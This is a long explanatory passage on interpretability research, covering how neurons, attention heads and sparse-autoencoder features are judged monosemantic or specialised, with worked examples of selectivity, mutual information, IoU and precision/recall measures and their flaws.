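# How researchers decide whether a unit in a neural network is specialised for one concept

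## What does it mean to say that a unit is specialised?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Nobody designs the intermediate steps, so people who want to know how a trained network works have to look inside it. This work is called interpretability, and researchers who do it often report that a component of a language model is "for" one thing, such as Arabic text, JavaScript code or repeated tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Such findings are useful because someone who knows which component responds to Arabic can monitor it or switch it off. But saying that a component is "for" Arabic makes several claims at once, and some of them can be true while others are false.

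Brain scientists argued over similar claims decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In 1953 Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina as "bug detectors", and Jerzy Konorski later proposed that single "gnostic" neurons stand for particular things. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT a made-up story about a surgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing all his "mother cells", then moves on to grandmother cells. The name "grandmother cell" stuck, mostly as a way to mock the idea that a single cell could stand for a particular person or thing. The rival view is that the brain uses a distributed code, in which a pattern across many cells stands for the grandmother. In 2005 Itzhak Fried, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and others made the single-cell idea harder to dismiss when they recorded from epilepsy patients and found cells that fired for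 pictures of Jennifer Aniston, or for Halle Berry's name as well as her face. But they had not ruled out that other actresses would set off the same cell, or that other cells responded to the same actress. They took their result as evidence for a sparse code, in which few cells respond to any one thing, rather than for grandmother cells.

### Three kinds of unit and what each one puts out

A unit here means any single component whose activity someone is interpreting. The units that matter in this report are neurons, attention heads and learned features. All three are easiest to describe inside a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads those numbers and adds its output to them.

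A neuron is part of a layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the simplest design, it takes a weighted sum of the residual stream $h$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get a single number, its activation $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$. A neuron "fires" when this number is far from zero. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how the neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so only the multiple of that vector changes from token to token. In many recent models the activation can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of its vector, so some researchers explain the two signs, or "poles", separately.

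An attention head moves information between tokens. For the token at position $t$, it computes weights $A_{t,s}$ that sum to one over the positions $s$ it can attend to, and writes the vector $\sum_s A_{t,s} W_O W_V h_s$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed matrices and $h_s$ is the head's input at position $s$. Unlike a neuron's contribution, this vector can point in a different direction each time, depending on what the head copies and from where. "The head fires on X" therefore has no definite meaning until researchers choose a number to measure the head's activity, such as the length of the vector or the weight on a particular token.

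A learned feature is not a part that the model came with. Researchers obtain it by training a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. The SAE rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of learned feature $i$, a number that is zero on most inputs, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $b$ is a constant. The SAE is trained to rebuild $x$ accurately, with a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$ that pushes most of them to zero. The output of a learned feature is thus an activation times a fixed vector, the same form as a neuron's. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors,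 and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact, and the same doubt applies to every claim about what a learned feature is "for".

For a few years the doubt seemed acceptable because studying neurons directly looked hopeless. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do, and several groups now study neurons directly again.

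Researchers can use ablation to test what a model uses any kind of unit for: they switch the unit off and see what the model then does worse. For a neuron, they set the activation to zero or to its average value, because zero would be abnormal for a neuron whose activation usually stays near some other number. For a head, they replace the vector, and for a learned feature, they subtract $f_i(x)\,d_i$. They can also ablate many units at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts layers (blocks of neurons, only some of which run on each token) of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which gives some support for judging a neuron mainly by its strong responses, at least in that model.

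### The neuron for cats and cars

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The classic example of a polysemantic unit is a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The original description, quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also includes cat legs. Researchers have found stranger mixtures in language models. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

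Some researchers require a unit to affect the model's behaviour as well as respond to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing those activations also affects the model's behaviour on both. By that standard, a neuron that fires on Korean text but has no effect on what the model does with Korean would not count as having a Korean meaning.

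The textbook case is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread it. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, so he was also retracting his own earlier reading. On his new account, the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. 高 attributes the old reading to the tools. Researchers used an algorithm to draw the image that most excited a neuron, and the drawings included whiskers and fur because the training set was full of cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm close to activation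 patterns from real photographs, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron.

If he is right, the neuron is polysemantic if you sort images by object but monosemantic if you sort them by outline. The essay argues more broadly that most neurons are readable in this way. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers that little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The claim about this one neuron is easier to check, because anyone with the network can feed it V shapes that are neither cats nor cars.

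### Superposition is an explanation, polysemanticity an observation

Why would training produce a neuron with several unrelated meanings? The usual answer is superposition: the network stores more features than a layer has neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. ("Feature" here means some property of the input that the network represents, whether or not an SAE has found it.)

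Suppose a network has two neurons, and feature A sets their activations to (1, 0), feature B to (0, 1) and feature C to (0.7, 0.7). Three features then share two neurons, and the first neuron is active for both A and C. A and B together, each at strength 0.7, produce the same activations as C alone. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, A and B rarely occur together, so this ambiguity does little harm to the network's performance. Sparsity also lets a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recover the separate features. Its sparsity penalty is about 1 for describing (0.7, 0.7) as C and 1.4 for describing it as A plus B, so training favours C.

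"Superposition" and "polysemanticity" mean different things, though people often use them as synonyms. Researchers observe polysemanticity in a unit, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about how a whole layer stores information. Either can occur without the other, though the two cases are not quite symmetrical.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so if every feature involves at least one neuron, some neuron must take part in at least two features. But those features may be related. A neuron shared by "Siamese cat" and "Persian cat" is monosemantic at the level of "cat", even if distinguishing the breeds depends on other neurons. The counting argument also doesn't show that any particular neuron is shared, because that neuron may take part in only one feature while others take part in several.

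Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. Their hypothetical model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token.

- If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain in that quarter of cases and has to guess among three options in the rest. Its average loss (the standard measure of prediction error, lower being better) is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$.
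- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two options, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

So training favours the neuron with two meanings. The model has stored only "A or B", and later layers cannot recover which one was present. This differs from superposition, in which a model stores A and B separately in a shared space. The example came out of experiments on models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons still did not each represent a single concept.

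Arithmetic can also produce neurons that seem polysemantic. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2]$, with some neurons that respond to $x+y$ and others to $x-y$. Anyone who varies one input at a time will find a neuron that fires when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large, and may call it polysemantic, even though the network has only two quantities to represent and is not short of neurons. One could reply that the neuron has a single concept, $x+y$, which is the same reasoning as in the V-shape argument.

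Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence for superposition, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis for large language models. They add that SAEs can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs does not prove it either. Cammarata says superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1. He proposes "recursive generalization" as a working hypothesis, in which a neuron acquires new meanings by small steps from old ones. He describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually fired on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Unlike superposition, this hypothesis predicts that the meanings that share a neuron should have a traceable history and not be an arbitrary mixture.

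### What "this unit is for X" can mean

The claim that a neuron is specialised for Arabic might mean only that it responds more strongly to Arabic than to other text (selectivity). It might also mean that the neuron fires only on Arabic (specificity), which is a stronger claim, or that it fires on all Arabic text (sensitivity), which is a different one. A neuron can easily meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, a neuron that fires on 90% of Arabic tokens and 5% of other tokens is selective for Arabic, but if only 1% of tokens are Arabic, most of its firing is on other text.

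All of that concerns when the neuron fires. Whether it does one job depends on what its firing changes later in the network. Tigges and colleagues focus mainly on this second question. They point out that whether a neuron is labelled "monosemantic" or "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept, so they describe neurons by their function in the computation and treat the similarity of the texts that activate them as secondary.

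Whether a unit seems specialised also depends on which concept it is tested against. Persian and Urdu use versions of the Arabic script, so a neuron that fires on Arabic, Persian and Urdu text is a poor detector of the Arabic language but may be a perfect detector of the script. The right concept may also be one that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that is identifiable across contexts, and they say it may have no natural human description. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see a unit that tracks entropy respond to warmth in one case and to the mixing of two gases in another, and would probably dismiss it as polysemantic.

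Whether a unit seems specialised can depend on whether it is judged by what activates it or by what it contributes to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", a name that an automatically generated description of when the neuron activates does not mention. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Whether the John neuron counts as specialised then depends on whether a shared first name is one concept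 or just a string of letters.

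## How is a unit's preference for one category measured?

The obvious way to test whether a neuron responds most strongly to Arabic is to sort texts by language and compare the neuron's average activation on each. Most measures of selectivity start from some version of this comparison. Researchers developed many of them on image-recognition networks, because large collections of photographs already had class labels such as "school bus" or "monarch butterfly".

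### Comparing averages

A common measure is the class selectivity index from *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), who adapted it from neuroscience to study whether networks rely on their selective units. They average a unit's activation over the test inputs in each class and compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

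where $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. It needs one class label per input.

The class selectivity index works only if activations are never negative. The networks that Morcos and colleagues studied met this condition, but many recent language models don't. A neuron that averages 1.0 on one class and −0.5 on the others would score 3, although the index is meant to range from 0 to 1. For a unit that never fires, the formula divides zero by zero. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add a tiny constant to the denominator, which gives such a unit a score of 0.

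Even when the index works as intended, it can give the same score to very different units. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes.

- Unit P averages 1.0 on class A and 0.1 on each of the nine others.
- Unit Q averages 1.0 on class A, 0.9 on class B and 0 on the remaining eight.

For both units the mean over the other nine classes is 0.1, so both score $(1.0 - 0.1)/(1.0 + 0.1) \approx 0.82$. But P has one preferred class and a weak response to everything else, while Q serves two classes almost equally. (If someone merged A and B into a single class, Q would score a perfect 1.)

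This gets worse as the number of classes grows, because each of the other classes has less weight in the average. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes. A unit that responded equally to 50 of them and not at all to the other 950 would still score 0.91.

Morcos and colleagues point out that the index can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. For example, a unit's activation might always be 0.91 on the first of ten classes, 0.92 on the second, and so on up to 1.00 on the tenth. The activation would be enough to identify the class, but the index would be only 0.03.

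Averages also hide how much the activation varies within a class. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) accounts for this by taking the difference between the average activation for images of the concept and the average for other images, then dividing it by the typical spread of the activations. Bocini then converts the result into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no separation. If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, the score is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random other image does. It needs only the labels "concept" and "not the concept". Bocini tested ten neurons in CLIP, a model that links images with text, and all ten scored about 1.00. High scores were expected because Bocini had picked the neurons for their high selectivity, but a score that can't rank them is of little use for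 comparing good candidates.

### Alternatives to the average

Mutual information repairs the failure that Morcos and colleagues describe. It measures how much the unit's activation $a$ reduces one's uncertainty about the class $c$:

$$I(a;c) = H(c) - H(c \mid a)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Calculating mutual information requires the same labels as the selectivity index. Mutual information ranges from 0 to the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes. The unit with ten slightly different outputs has this maximum value.

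Mutual information also distinguishes P from Q, but it gives the less specialised unit, Q, the higher score because it measures how informative a unit is, not how specialised it is. Suppose each unit always outputs exactly its class average. P's activation then shows only whether the class is A, which provides 0.47 bits of information. Q's activation shows whether the class is A, B or neither, which provides 0.92 bits.

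Class selectivity and mutual information can also move in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained image networks with and without batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training. Units in the networks with batch normalisation had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, ignore most of the data and look only at the $N = 100$ images that excite a neuron most. They find the smallest number of classes, $M$, that accounts for a chosen share of the neuron's activation on those images. Their index is

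$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

This is 1 if a single class is enough and 0 if every image belongs to a different class. They set the share to 100% in their experiments, so $M$ was the number of different classes among the 100 images. The method again needs one class label per image, and it produces a list of the classes as well as a number.

The list is more useful than the index. If Q's top 100 mixes images of A and B, the list includes both classes, but the index is still 0.99. With only ten classes in the dataset, $M$ can't exceed 10 and no unit can score below 0.91. Scores can go lower on ImageNet, where Rafegas and colleagues found that over half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of the network they studied scored above 0.6. They consider that very selective for a dataset of this size, though a neuron can pass 0.6 with as many as 40 classes among its 100 images. The method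 can also miss a second class completely. If every image of A excites Q more than any image of B does, the top 100 may contain only A.

All these measures treat an image as a whole, so they can't distinguish a unit that responds to buses from one that responds to the roads under them. A convolutional unit, the usual kind in image networks, produces a grid of activations that covers the image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this grid to check where the unit fires. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures cover the whole image.

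For each unit $k$, they find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the image and mark the region $M_k$ where the activation is above that level. Then they compare this region with the region $L_c$ that carries the label for concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

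Intersection over union measures how closely the image regions where a unit is strongly active match the regions labelled with a concept. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count summed over images. The score is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

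This threshold is very low, since two regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises it as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that even in the most "interpretable" network only a small fraction of units pass. The units that Bau and colleagues display on their project page score between about 0.09 and 0.29.

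The method itself partly explains the low scores. Each unit's marked region covers only about 0.5% of positions, so a unit can't match a large concept well. For a colour that fills 10% of all pixels, even a unit that fired only on that colour would score about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This makes comparisons between networks safer but doesn't justify calling a particular unit a "bus detector".

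A control experiment gives better evidence that the labels mean something. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and replaced them with random mixtures of the same units. The mixtures contained the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the 0.04 threshold were so low that almost anything could pass, the mixing would have made little difference. I think this kind of control is more informative than the threshold, and researchers could apply it to the other measures too.

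Network Dissection depends heavily on which concepts have labels. Human raters judged 71% of the method's labels to be good descriptions in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early units respond to. If Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, Network Dissection could find this only with a dataset that had labelled V shapes. A unit can also pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the best match, so a unit like Q would count as a detector for A alone.

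### Different verdicts on the same units

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units and found that they disagreed badly. They ran about 720,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and recorded some 5,200 units in three layers. In the layer called fc7, they analysed 2,239 units:

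- 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9.
- Only 14 had more than 90% of their 60 most exciting images in a single class.

The first number is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because a unit can reach 0.9 while responding equally to 50 classes. The second is a stricter test because the other 999 classes contain so many images. If one in a thousand of those images activates a unit strongly, there are about 720 candidates for 60 places.

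Even a unit that scores well on both measures may not be a good detector. One unit in the layer fc6 has an index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show monarch butterflies. But 72 of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images don't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues found no unit in the three layers that was activated more by every image of one class than by any image of the other classes.

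The measures can also disagree about which class a unit prefers. Gale and colleagues used an algorithm to generate images that excite each unit strongly, then asked volunteers whether the images shared an object. In the last convolutional layer, at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object for only about 4% of units (roughly 11). The volunteers' answer did not match the class identified by the selectivity index for any of these units. One unit's images looked like dogs to the volunteers, and the photograph that excited it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its average activation was highest for the class "monitor". This can happen if a unit responds moderately to most pictures of monitors and very strongly to a few pictures of dogs.

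Network Dissection did no better in the comparison. Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest overlap scores for "bus" in three networks, and none of them had 75% of its top 60 images in one class, the standard earlier researchers had set for an object detector. This is weaker evidence against Network Dissection than it seems, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. A street scene labelled as something else would not count as a bus image, even if the unit correctly fired on a bus in the background.

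Gale and colleagues conclude that the networks contain no object detectors, though they accept that how selective a unit must be to count as one is partly a matter of terminology. Their results at least show that calling a unit "highly selective" means little unless the researcher also names the measure.

### Scores for learned features

SAEs are meant to produce units that are more specialised than neurons, which gave researchers a new reason to want a good measure of specialisation. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) say there is still no consensus on how to check this, and they propose a score that needs no labels. Most alternatives need labels. For example, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) treats each learned feature as either on or off and looks for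 the one that best matches each attribute that people have marked in a set of images.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that on-or-off comparisons and averages both throw away too much. A unit may fire for several concepts but at clearly different strengths. Their score uses the whole distribution of activations. For each of $k$ concepts, they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of the unit's activation on inputs with that concept, and they write $M$ for the average of the $k$ distributions. The score, as Fereidouni and colleagues define it, is

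$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much several distributions differ. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Every input (or every word, for word-level concepts) needs a label from a fixed set of concepts.

When the concepts are equally common, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information between activation and concept, so the score is also biased towards units that distinguish many concepts. With the same fixed outputs as before, P scores 0.38 and Q scores 0.53, while the unit with ten slightly different outputs scores 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, and say that a unit may still count as monosemantic if its responses to several concepts are well separated. This differs from the usual meaning of the term, which doesn't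 depend on how well a unit separates its concepts.

The formula would also give a low score to a perfectly specialised unit. A unit that fires at a fixed strength on class A and stays at zero on the other nine classes would get the same score as P, 0.38. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this with a special rule that gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from a single concept.

They compared raw neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with the features of two SAEs trained on it. These are the average scores:

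| Labelled concepts | Raw neurons | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAE features score higher on every dataset, and the larger SAE beats the smaller one. But some of the gap may come from the special rule, because SAE features are zero on most inputs and so are much more likely than raw neurons to fire for only one of the labelled concepts. Also, a "neuron" in this study is one of the numbers in a layer's hidden state, not an MLP neuron, so the result doesn't settle whether SAE features are more specialised than the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.

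A cruder comparison that doesn't use the rule gives a similar result. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the listed raw neurons and 18% of the listed features from the smaller SAE appeared on all four lists. This supports the claim that SAEs reduce overlap, but it also means that many of the most active features still respond to all four parts of speech.

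The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, starts from a concept and not from a unit. It needs a set of texts with labels for whether the concept, such as toxicity, is present or absent. The calculation has three parts:

- **Capacity** is the accuracy $a_0$ of the best single feature at sorting the texts into "present" and "absent".
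- **Local disentanglement** is $2(a_0 - a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best remaining feature after removing the first. It is high if no other feature can do the job.
- **Global disentanglement** is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from letting a decision tree use more and more features. It is high if extra features don't help.

The overall score is the capacity times the average of the local and global scores. For one publicly available SAE, Härle and colleagues found a capacity of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. This gives $0.75 \times (0.10 + 0.79)/2 \approx 0.33$, or 0.34 using their unrounded figures.

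The scale nominally runs from 0 to 1, but features with no information about the concept score 0.25 when half the texts contain it. Such features sort the texts with an accuracy of 0.5. Removing the best feature doesn't change this accuracy, so the local score is 0, and adding more features doesn't improve it, so the global score is 1. Multiplying the accuracy by the average of these two scores gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

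Across toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, Härle and colleagues report an average score of 0.27 for an ordinary SAE, barely above the score for useless features. Its best features were still 70% accurate on average, and the score was low mostly because another feature did almost as well after they removed the best one. They also trained a "guided" SAE, which reserves one feature for each concept and uses the labels during training. It scored 0.52, but training on the labels would be expected to improve the score. The ordinary SAE's low score may not be typical, because it had 2,048 features active at once, compared with about 100 in the SAEs in the table above.

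A more basic limitation is that the score tests whether only one feature represents a concept, but hardly tests whether that feature also represents other concepts. Suppose unit Q can't distinguish A from B, and half the test inputs come from A while the rest come equally from the other nine classes. Q then gets only the B inputs wrong, which are one in eighteen of all test inputs, and it scores 0.89 if no other unit carries any information about A. By contrast, a feature that detects A perfectly and responds only to A scores 0.5 if the SAE contains an identical copy of it.

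## Does the unit fire only for the concept, and every time the concept appears?

The measures in the previous section compare how strongly a unit responds to different categories. Anyone who wants to use a unit as a detector, say to flag Arabic text, also needs to know how many of its firings are false alarms and how much Arabic it misses. Specificity is the share of the unit's firings in which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. If $C$ means that the concept is present and $F$ that the unit fires, then

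$$\text{specificity} = P(C \mid F), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(F \mid C)$$

In statistics, precision measures how often the concept is present when the unit fires, and recall measures how often the unit fires when the concept is present. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity", but they use "specificity" to mean the share of healthy people who test negative, which differs from precision. For a unit, specificity would be the share of tokens without the concept on which it does not fire.

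The two meanings of "specificity" can give very different numbers when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept is present in 0.1% of tokens, and a unit fires on 90% of those tokens and on 0.1% of the rest. In a million tokens, the unit fires on 900 of the 1,000 tokens with the concept and on 999 of the 999,000 without it. Only 900 of its 1,899 firings are correct, so its specificity is about 47% in the interpretability sense, but 99.9% in the medical sense. To reach 90% in the interpretability sense, the unit could fire on only about one in 10,000 of the tokens without the concept.

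Specificity therefore depends on the dataset as well as the unit. If the concept appeared in 10% of tokens and the two firing rates stayed the same, specificity would be 99%. A specificity figure measured on a dataset full of code doesn't apply to ordinary web text.

Plain accuracy is no help with rare concepts, because a unit that never fired would be right about 99.9% of the tokens in the first example. Researchers who want a single number often use the F1 score, which is high only if specificity and sensitivity are both high:

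$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The unit in the first example scores 0.62.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to show why both halves matter. A neuron sees six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires only on the dogs and the cat. These are the scores for four possible descriptions of the neuron:

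| Description | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Specificity alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad. Sensitivity alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. (Oikarinen and colleagues call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision", because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity and not the reverse.)

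They then tested 18 measures on real and simulated neurons. They took the correct labels for each neuron and either deleted half of them at random or added as many wrong ones. A good measure should fall in both cases, but only five reliably did: F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. When half the labels were deleted, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of real neurons. Many selectivity measures start from the plain difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept, which failed the same test.

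### Why the strongest examples mislead

The most common way to identify a unit's concept is to look at the ten or twenty inputs that activate it most and name what they share. At best this measures specificity, and only for the strongest activations. It doesn't measure sensitivity, because an input that contains the concept but doesn't activate the unit never appears on the list. The list also comes from only one dataset.

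In the best-known warning, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can seem to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. Suppose, for example, that the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in one collection of text all come from recipes, while the top ten in another collection all come from chemistry manuals. A researcher with only the first collection would conclude that the neuron was for cooking, although it might respond to step-by-step instructions of any kind.

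Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. For instance, if sentences with similar meanings produce similar activations, the ones that activate a neuron most may resemble one another whatever the neuron responds to. The researchers found the same effect for combinations of neurons, which suggests that replacing neurons with learned features doesn't automatically remove the problem.

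Bricken and colleagues also warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only the top examples. To judge how interpretable their units were, they divided the range from zero to each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. Examples from the stronger intervals fitted their interpretations better than those from the weaker ones. This sampling reveals meanings that the top examples miss, but it doesn't directly measure specificity. If most of a unit's firings are weak, taking the same number of samples from each interval overrepresents the strong ones.

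### Checking a unit against an independent rule

To measure specificity and sensitivity, researchers need a way to tell, without using the unit, whether the concept is present. For a few concepts they can write a simple rule, as Bricken and colleagues did for a learned feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so a program can estimate how much more likely a token is to appear in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole. Persian and Urdu also count as correct because they use the same script.

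By this rule, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. This share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

How much the weak firings matter depends on the purpose. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so weak firings have little effect. They concede that this argument is less secure for larger models. Someone using the feature to detect Arabic could set the threshold at 5 and get few false alarms, but would miss any Arabic that activates the feature less strongly. A specificity figure is therefore incomplete without a threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known, counts any activation above zero as a firing, the threshold that would give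 a feature like this one its lowest specificity.

The Arabic feature does less well on sensitivity, because it misses some Arabic text. In a sample of random text, it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Some Arabic characters are also split into two tokens, and the feature usually fires only on the second. In both cases, another feature fires on the tokens that this one misses. The correlation between the feature's activity and the rule was 0.74 over 40 million tokens, which is high but leaves room for many misses and false positives. The SAE represents Arabic script with several features, so calling any one of them "the Arabic feature" is slightly misleading.

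Sometimes a feature and the rule used to test it disagree because the rule is wrong. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, using a rule that recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the disagreements they examined, the text was DNA that the rule had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. Another feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, but its correlation with the base64 rule was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues think this is mostly because the rule was too broad. It also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

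These explanations are plausible, but if researchers assume the rule is wrong whenever it disagrees with the unit, no result can count against their interpretation. They can reduce this risk by committing to the concept in advance and testing alternatives that would make different predictions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this question in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and found a feature in a small two-layer language model that they describe as "'board' is next by induction". Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has already occurred and "black" appears again, the model can predict that "board" comes next, and the feature fires on the second "black".

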